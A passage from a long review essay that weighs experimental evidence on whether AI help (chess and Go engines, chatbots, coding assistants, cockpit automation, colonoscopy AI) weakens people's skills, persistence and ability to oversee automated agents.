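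The effect is usually small. The researchers picked positions where they expected the model's choice to win at least 20 percentage points more often than Stockfish's. In their simulations of ordinary positions, the model's advantage ranged from about 0.3 percentage points for the strongest players to a little over 2 for the weakest. The advantage disappeared when the simulated help came often enough, because a player who will also be given the next move doesn't need to understand the last one. People who follow constant suggestions can therefore do well until the suggestions stop. An engineer who takes over a half-finished job from an agent may have the same problem, since the agent's steps may suit the agent better than the engineer.

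### Studying the answer afterwards

In the 12-week trial, students without the button often saw the best move too, but only after they had tried to find it. The timing of the answer may therefore matter more than whether people see it at all.

The most encouraging evidence for this comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a former world champion, and programs of similar strength became available to players the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. If a move left the player with a 47% chance of winning when the best move would have left 50%, it scored 97 out of 100. The scores improved little in 66 years, then rose sharply after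 2016 and 2017. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, cites another study that found an improvement of about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players in that study gained considerably more than older ones.

The professionals might simply have memorized the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would be of little use:

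- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the program's first choice, and these had improved as well.
- Moves 21 to 50 had improved, although by move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the data.
- Players also chose better replies when their opponent had just departed from the program's line of play.

This makes it unlikely that players were only playing memorized sequences. They could still have memorized smaller patterns that appear in many positions, but knowing which patterns work is a large part of being good at Go.

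The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Go players use AI programs for teaching and for reviewing games, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. They have to play their matches without them, so every match is practice and a test of what they have learned. Someone who works with a suggestion interface all day may never get practice working without help.

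Ordinary chess players seem to benefit much less from the same opportunity. On the free website Lichess, anyone can have Stockfish show the best move at every point in a finished game. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) collected 403,010 games that 52,251 people had played against computer opponents. They checked whether people who had analyzed more of their past games went on to play more accurately. In an earlier version, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, they concluded that feedback on losses improves later play and feedback on wins makes it worse. But players analyzed 21% of their wins and only 11% of their losses.

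The current version still shows the raw pattern. On a 100-point scale, later accuracy is about 0.05 points higher for each loss a player analyzed and about 0.05 points lower for each win analyzed. A player would have to analyze 20 losses to gain one point, while accuracy typically varies by about 6.5 points from game to game.

But Riedl and Bogert no longer think that the feedback causes either effect. Keen players analyze more games, especially losses, and would improve anyway. To allow for this, they used two things that affect whether players analyze a game but supposedly have no other connection with how well those players do. One was whether the player had discovered the feature yet, and the other was how many games other people analyzed that day, which falls when the servers are down. After this correction, the effect of feedback was zero for both wins and losses.

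The correction is imperfect because keen players probably discover the feature sooner. Riedl and Bogert also couldn't tell whether people studied the analysis or just glanced at it. Their data are consistent with post-game feedback helping people who work through it but not most people who click on it. This would also fit the Go results, because professionals have strong reasons to study hard.

Everyone on Lichess learns from the same program, which may cause a further problem. The variety of openings played across the site fell after updates to the analysis feature, although it rose after other updates. Comparing alternatives is part of long-horizon judgment, and reviewers who all learned from one system may think of the same few alternatives and miss the same others.

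### Feedback on how people plan

All of these programs show people what they should have played. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, instead built an automated tutor that gave people feedback on how they should have made their decisions.

In the game, a player moves a spider three steps from the centre of a web to its edge, collecting a reward at each step. Rewards can be negative, and each is hidden until the player pays $1 to see it. They range from −4 to 4 at the first step, −8 to 8 at the second and −48 to 48 at the third. The best strategy is to look at the far ends first and, on finding a 48, move there without paying to see more. That path is worth at least 48 − 4 − 8 = 36, while a path ending in the next-highest reward, 24, is worth at most 24 + 4 + 8 = 36.

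Because players had to click to reveal rewards, the tutor could track what they looked at and in what order. If they clicked in the wrong place, or moved without looking, it made them wait and highlighted what they should have inspected. The delay for acting without planning was 42 seconds. A second group had a similar delay but got feedback only on their first move, such as being told they should have gone left. A third group practised without feedback. Nobody had help in the tests that followed. A score of 0 means choosing paths at random, and 100 means playing about as well as possible.

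| Test after training | People recruited | Feedback on planning | Feedback on the move | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three-step game | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A five-step game about routing flights | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| The five-step game, a day later | 297 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 1,380 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first test, participants whose tutor had commented on their planning began by looking at a far end in 98% of games, compared with about 65% for the other two groups. This change accounted for the whole improvement in scores. The tutor also helped in another experiment where the rewards were equally large at every step, so there was no simple rule to learn.

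The road trip was the hardest test of transfer. People looked up hotel prices in a search engine, and the route had to end in a city with an airport, where prices varied most. The tutor's students did slightly better than people who had practised without feedback, but their advantage over the group with feedback on moves could have been due to chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer outside the laboratory, because people doing two tasks in one experiment have reason to suspect that the tasks are connected.

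They also found that people kept using the strategy in a setting where it was not especially effective. So the tutor taught a good procedure without teaching people to recognize when it applies. Someone who oversees agents would need to learn both. Such a tutor would also be harder to build for them, because most of what a reviewer considers while reading a plan leaves no clicks for software to record.

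In another experiment, the delay proved essential. People who got both the delay and the explanation scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for people with no feedback. Neither the delay alone (77.7) nor the explanation alone (71.8) made a significant difference. O'Hara and Payne had already found that people plan more when moves are slow. Callaway and colleagues added a delay that depended on how badly someone had planned. When combined with an explanation, this delay led people to plan better even after the delays had stopped.

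### When seeing the answer is enough

Feedback on each move taught people nothing extra in the spider game, but students in the 12-week chess trial who were shown the moves they had missed afterwards improved a great deal. The practice itself may account for much of their improvement, but the chess feedback was also easier to learn from. The rewards in the spider's web change every time, so knowing that left was correct in one web doesn't help in the next. The feedback could even mislead players, because the software judged moves using rewards they hadn't seen, so someone who planned perfectly could still be told they had gone the wrong way. In chess, the whole position is visible, so a student can work out why the missed move was good and recognize the idea in a later game. The platform's explanations made that easier.

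An answer is therefore most likely to improve planning when people have already tried the problem and can reconstruct the reasons for the answer. People who see the move first have less need to do either. Education researchers call the tension between helping people and leaving them to struggle the "assistance dilemma," and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) treats the timing of help and how much it reveals as separate parts of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments in which the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. This suggests that what the help contains matters even when it comes before people try the problem.

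Approving an agent's steps is usually the less useful kind of practice. The person sees the proposal before thinking about the problem, and the only feedback is whether something goes wrong later. In the database job, suppose that copying damages records one time in five. Deleting the backup first is then the worse plan on average, but a programmer who approves it on five such jobs has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing harm. After five successes, that programmer would believe the plan was sound.

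## Skill and persistence after help from a chatbot

A chatbot will attempt almost any task, so it can take over much more of the practice that builds skill than a chess program, which can help only with chess. Researchers have tested the effects mainly by taking the chatbot away and comparing people's performance with that of people who never had it. Most of these experiments with maths and programming found that people who had used the chatbot did worse, while several with writing and customer support found that they did better.

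### A few minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning for the last three. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

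The table shows how people did on the final three problems of each experiment, when nobody had a chatbot.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, chatbot group | Solved, comparison group | Skipped, chatbot group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

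The first gap is probably too large, for a reason Liu and colleagues point out. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test without being able to do fractions. Exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the chatbot group.

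This could account for nearly all of the difference. If the two groups were equally able at the start, almost a quarter of the people left in the chatbot group would have been excluded had they worked alone. Suppose those people could solve only one in ten of the final problems, and everyone else did as well as the comparison group. The chatbot group would average about 59% even if the chatbot had done no harm.

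In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the chatbot appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions people had already seen, and removed it when they removed the chatbot. The gap in solving shrank to six points but was still significant (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). This was the better of the two fraction experiments, and it provides decent evidence of a small drop in performance but weak evidence that people gave up more.

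The third experiment, with 201 people and reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test, provides better evidence about giving up. People had the chatbot for five questions and then answered three without it. Those who had used it solved fewer and skipped more, and both differences were significant. (The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.)

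### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. This difference suggests, but does not establish, that asking for answers lowered scores and asking for hints did not.

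But people chose how to use the chatbot, and someone who wants to finish quickly will probably both ask for answers and skip hard problems. The remaining 12% of the group, who said they hadn't used the chatbot, solved 89% of the final problems. The comparison group hadn't used a chatbot either but scored 12 percentage points lower, so the non-users must have been more able or more willing to try. The test at the start found no significant differences between any of these groups, but it had only three easy problems, so it could also have missed similar differences between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

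The chess trial's data on requests for moves had the same problem, as does most research on "good" and "bad" ways of using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that many experiments randomize who gets access to AI but only observe how people use it.

Even the randomized difference isn't skill loss in the usual sense, because adults don't forget the fractions they learned at school in ten minutes. The comparison group had more recent practice, having just solved a series of problems unaided, and there was no third group that rested instead. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. They didn't test either explanation. The final problems also came immediately, so the study doesn't show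 whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

### A school term with two chatbots

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested learning over a longer period, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The students attended four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

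The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a guided tutor based on the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutor with solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. In practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot students scored 17% lower than those with only books, while the tutor students scored about the same as the books-only group.

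The 17% loss is small in absolute terms because the exams were hard. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports an average exam score of 0.32 out of 1 without AI and a loss of 0.054 from the plain chatbot. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not improve exam scores. Its guidance prevented harm, but a teacher looking at the practice scores would have expected much higher exam scores.

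Students also misjudged how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who doesn't realize they have learned less may see no need for a second opinion.

The plain chatbot gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, so some students may have learned its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues think the loss came mainly from students using the chatbot as a "crutch", and their data mostly support this. In their model, about two thirds of the loss would remain if the chatbot had made no mistakes. But the estimate of this remaining loss is imprecise and doesn't differ significantly from zero, so mistakes may have contributed more than the researchers suggest. Current models make far fewer mistakes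 in school maths, which reduces that source of harm but makes copying the answer more attractive.

A much larger dataset suggests that students behave this way outside experiments too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to work with a graph on the screen. Between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% for college students and 31% for high-school students, but hardly changed for ten-year-olds. The difference in time disappeared in supervised tests, so students hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

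In a separate set of supervised placement tests, Rismanchian and colleagues found that the odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems, though the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. A 25% fall in the odds would lower a student's chance of getting a problem right from 60% to 53%. The records don't show who used AI, so the link between less study time and weaker knowledge is an inference, though the pattern is hard to explain another way.

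### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a task much more relevant to supervising a coding agent than fractions are. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to check code written by AI.

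The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points, which is 15% of the total. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, and nobody with AI did.

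The gap between people with and without AI was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. An Anthropic engineer made a similar point about how people come to understand a system by debugging it by hand. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, and with 26 people in each group, the result needs repeating.

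The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Twelve people had it write all the code, gradually came to let it do so, or repeatedly asked it to check and fix their work. These three groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Three who asked for explanations along with the code averaged 68%. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%.

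About half of the AI users learned roughly as much as people without AI, or more. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can hand over the writing to AI and still understand the result. But the best score comes from only two people, and participants chose their own approach rather than being assigned one.

Participants had to type a request before the assistant did anything, and some spent up to six minutes on a single request. Shen and Tamkin think that composing requests made people consider the problem, and they expect greater losses from autocomplete and coding agents, which require less of this effort. Their guess is reasonable, and if it is right, their result underestimates the loss from suggestion interfaces. However, they didn't compare those interfaces with the chat assistant.

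*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar result with 55 students. Immediately after a programming session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. When the researchers asked again later, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line isn't the same as understanding a program, but many of the AI users had finished programs they hardly knew.

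None of these studies covers more than a few sessions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Competitive programmers usually have to find a method before they write any code, so this is closer to planning than a quiz about a programming library is. Users with stronger signs of AI use in their records improved more slowly, except among those selected for two major international contests that ban AI. Perhaps the contests select people who use AI without letting it replace their practice. But the data can't show whether AI use slowed people's improvement or people turned to AI because they had stopped improving.

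Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies suggest that people in online experiments may use AI even when told not to. In the first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record people's screens. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, but if some did, the results could be wrong in either direction.

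### Support workers during an outage

The most direct evidence against the worry that AI suggestions weaken judgment comes from a workplace. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support workers as a software company introduced a tool that suggested replies during live chats. The tool only made suggestions, which workers could send, edit or ignore. With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled workers gained most.

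The tool sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, workers who had used it for about three months handled chats faster than they had before they got it. If the suggestions had weakened their skills, they should have been slower. Workers who had used the tool for only a month were hardly any faster. The improvement appeared among workers who usually followed the suggestions, not among those who often ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think workers learned by trying the suggested replies and seeing how customers responded.

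This is the opposite of what happened with the chess button, and it comes from months of real use. There are several reasons to be careful with it, though:

- The estimates are noisy. Chats during outages appeared to shorten even more than chats with the tool working, which suggests that the outages happened to coincide with easier chats.
- For outages, the researchers could measure only how long chats lasted, and a shorter chat may or may not have solved the customer's problem.
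- Even when the tool was working, 30–40% of chats had no suggestions, and workers followed only 38% of the suggestions they got. So they never stopped practising on their own.

The most skilled workers gained little. They followed more suggestions over time, although their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar split from a randomized trial at the online retailer Alibaba, where customer ratings rose for the workers who had been rated lowest and fell for those rated highest. It leaves long-run skill loss to future research. If suggestions bring everyone closer to the same standard, they could improve a company's average performance while weakening the expertise of the people best able to catch the tool's mistakes, though neither study establishes that this happens.

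### Cover letters and essays

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found a clearer benefit in a randomized experiment with 2,238 adults. Everyone learned five principles of good writing. Some people then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, some practised without it, and the rest didn't practise. A day later, everyone rewrote another letter without AI. Although they had put in less effort, the people who had practised with AI wrote letters that were 0.41 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone. About 65% of a separate group had predicted the opposite result.

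People who practised alone did not write detectably better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all, so the AI tool replaced practice that wasn't teaching anyone much. In a further experiment, people who only read a letter written by AI, without editing it, improved just as much as those who practised with the tool. Seeing an example of a good letter probably caused the improvement. The scoring also favoured people who had seen such an example, because an AI model rated the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. When human readers compared pairs of letters from the first experiment, they would have interviewed the AI group's writers 54% of the time and the writers who had practised alone 50% of the time.

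In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students at an American college studied an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and wrote an essay about it in up to 35 minutes. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students got 63% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the others. A week later they were still about five percentage points ahead. The advantage was 0.27 standard deviations both times.

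Some of the immediate advantage came from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules in the test that followed, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for up to a third of the effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that the effect falls to 0.15 standard deviations when students who admitted breaking the rules are excluded.

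The students also wrote a second essay a week later, with no AI and no notes. Graders rated the AI group's essays significantly higher for style and relevance, but not for accuracy, use of evidence, organization or overall quality. The essays come closest to testing judgment, since students had to weigh causes or compare options, but the AI group's benefit on them is uncertain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned or could apply elsewhere.

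Another study of essay writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies with small samples. It is also weak evidence of lost skill, because brain activity during a task reflects how people are doing that task. People who let a chatbot write for them would probably show less activity even if they hadn't become worse at thinking or writing. The study deserves little weight beside experiments that tested people afterwards.

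### When the help replaces the practice

Contractor and Reyes pooled their own results with those of 13 randomized experiments and found that AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average. The experiments tested very different kinds of help, so this average doesn't represent a single effect of AI on learning. They point out that the losses often came where AI could do the practice for people, and the gains where it acted as a coach.

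That explains much of the disagreement. In the Turkish school, students had to solve exam problems very like those the chatbot had solved for them. In the college experiment, the chatbot mostly saved students drafting time, which they spent reading and searching for information, and the test was about facts. Support workers saw good replies and found out within seconds how customers reacted.

How long students study also matters. Contractor and Reyes kept students in a room for a fixed period, and those with AI studied as long as those without it. They warn that people normally use AI to save time, so their results measure learning per hour rather than total learning. The ALEKS students, who were free to stop early, spent much less time on the problems a chatbot could solve.

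A person who approves an agent's steps all day is poorly placed to learn, because the agent does the work that would give them practice and people use agents to save time. They do see many examples of competent work, as the support workers did, and could learn a lot by reading them closely, but they would rarely get feedback as quickly.

### What fractions and quizzes leave out

None of these experiments measured long-horizon judgment. A fraction problem has one right answer, a known method and at most a few steps. Shen and Tamkin's quiz is more relevant, but it covered seven concepts from one library, which people had been using for half an hour. Someone who can find errors in code might notice a faulty command in the database job but miss a correct command that comes too early.

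The results on giving up are more relevant, because checking a plan takes persistence. If the dangerous step is the fifteenth, a reviewer with a 1% chance of giving up at each step will reach it 87% of the time, while one with a 3% chance will reach it only 65% of the time. A drop in persistence that makes little difference in a three-question test could therefore have a large effect in a long review.

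Liu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about real reviewers, though. Participants earned a flat fee for problems that had no consequences, so skipping was a sensible way to finish sooner. A programmer responsible for a customer database has better reasons to continue. On the other hand, participants had to press a button to give up, which left a record. A reviewer who stops reading halfway through a plan can still approve it, and the approval will look the same as if they had read to the end.

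## Skill loss in trained professionals

Companies will often want experienced people to oversee their agents, and the main risk for experts is losing skills they already have, rather than failing to learn them. The best evidence comes from airline pilots and from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Automation now does part of the work in both jobs, and researchers have tested how well people do that part without it.

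### Flying without the computer

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. According to Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, these pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls. But they had become much worse at recalling procedures, tracking which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognizing abnormal situations.

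Much of an airline pilot's work is now supervision. An autopilot moves the controls, and a flight management computer follows the planned route. The crew are supposed to check this work, for example by roughly calculating for themselves where to start the descent. Casner and colleagues asked whether pilots who work this way keep the skills they would need without the computer.

Researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a NASA simulator. Sometimes the pilots flew by hand while following the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. This is the closest thing in a cockpit to a suggestion interface. At other times they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. To test the thinking side of flying, the researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill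 all 16 had practised a good deal in their early training.

The pilots' hand-flying skills had declined little. While flying by hand toward the airport area, they went off course on one of 96 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on 10. They did about as well without the flight director as with it, though only two of the 16 ever practised without it. Their control slipped in the busiest phase, after they abandoned a landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments by more than 10 knots.

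The pilots did worse at navigation. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven were at least two nautical miles off in identifying the point where they should abandon the landing. Six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three had descended below the permitted minimum. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had read off the chart and said aloud. Most pilots got each task right, but only one completed the whole sequence without an error.

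The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument faults, then introduced three such faults. The table shows what the 16 pilots did and how many of them did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or came close to a stall | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
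| Heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five who didn't check another altimeter left their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times before they had the aircraft under control. Someone overseeing an agent could similarly sense that something is wrong and still approve the next step.

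Casner told the news service Inside Science that pilots without the computer have to build a picture of the flight, rely on it and keep updating it, which is "flat-out intellectual work." A programmer supervising the database job needs a similar picture of which records the agent has copied and what is left to restore from. Nobody has tested whether the same split holds in software, but if it does, that programmer might still read and write code fluently while losing the ability to keep track of the job as a whole.

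### Disuse and attention

Casner and colleagues explain the split with the theory of skill decay that Mengelkoch's team had supported, in which unused skills fade at different rates. A movement practised until it needs no thought can last a long time without further practice, but a skill that depends on recalling steps and working out the current situation needs frequent practice, however well it was learned. Aviation rules reflect this difference by letting a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years fly by sight without passengers, but allowing a pilot to fly on instruments only within six months of last doing so.

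The pilots' results fit this theory but don't establish it. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. They relied on the pilots' own word that they had once navigated well by beacon. The two kinds of skill had also had different amounts of practice. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none ever practised navigating by beacon, so lack of practice might explain the gap without any difference in how fast the skills fade. The good results without the flight director count against this explanation, since hardly anyone practised that either. (Following the flight director by hand would still exercise the hands, though Casner and colleagues doubt that it keeps instrument scanning sharp.)

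Crews were supposed to follow the computer's work all along, which should have kept their navigation in practice. To check whether they were following it, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76).

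Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep the skill if they follow the computer closely and lose it if they stop. If so, supervising can be practice, which is more hopeful than Bainbridge's view that operators who only watch will get worse. But the correlation of 0.56 comes from 16 pilots, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who daydream may also be worse at any task that takes concentration, even without years of automation.

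Pilots who said their airline had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots rehearse a few familiar failures in this training, which would not prepare them for an unfamiliar one.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, as pilots may have done with automation. The most widely discussed evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen, and the doctor decides whether each one is real.

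*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

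Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experts, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and 28 years of experience on average. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. There are several candidates.

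- *Patients.* The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients were having the examination, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.
- *Workload.* Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busy doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.
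- *Regression to the mean.* An unusually high detection rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two centres that started highest and fell furthest. It may apply to individual doctors as well. The rate for the five women among them fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about 26 of those.

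In Poland, the detection rate in examinations done with AI after it arrived was only 25.3%. In randomized trials, AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so with similar patients and equally careful doctors, it should have pushed the Polish rate well above the earlier 28.4%. The low rate makes a change in patients or workload a more plausible explanation, because such a change would lower detection both with and without AI. But doctors becoming less careful in general would also lower both rates, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of AI on the doctors.

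Budzyń and colleagues point out that the same figures could make AI look more helpful than it is. Anyone who looked only at the later months would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. If exposure to AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare their results with and without AI will overstate how much it helps.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. The analysis includes 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor, and the doctors did nearly as many without it during the same months. A skill built over decades should not decay that fast, especially while the doctors are still using it. Recognizing a growth also seems more like scanning instruments, a skill the pilots had kept, than like navigating.

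Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in how they search, which could come and go quickly. An experiment by Troya and colleagues provides some evidence for such a change: doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish result, take the shorter distance to mean that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching for polyps.

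Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the study, offer a more benign interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and may focus on something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish researchers didn't measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else.

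In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) for the finding that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. That finding is less reassuring than the 747 simulator results, though Casner and colleagues also found some rustiness in hand flying.

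### Results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian team has since looked for lasting skill loss and found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI was significantly different from its rate before.

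For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty still allows for a fall to about 23%, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The study might also have missed a real effect. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more, and some doctors disliked its alerts, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The researchers also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, which left out the small growths that AI mostly helps with and that doctors might therefore stop looking for.

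Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. In the experienced group, the average examination after AI use ended came about four months later than the average one with AI. If AI makes doctors less watchful for only a few weeks, both results could be right.

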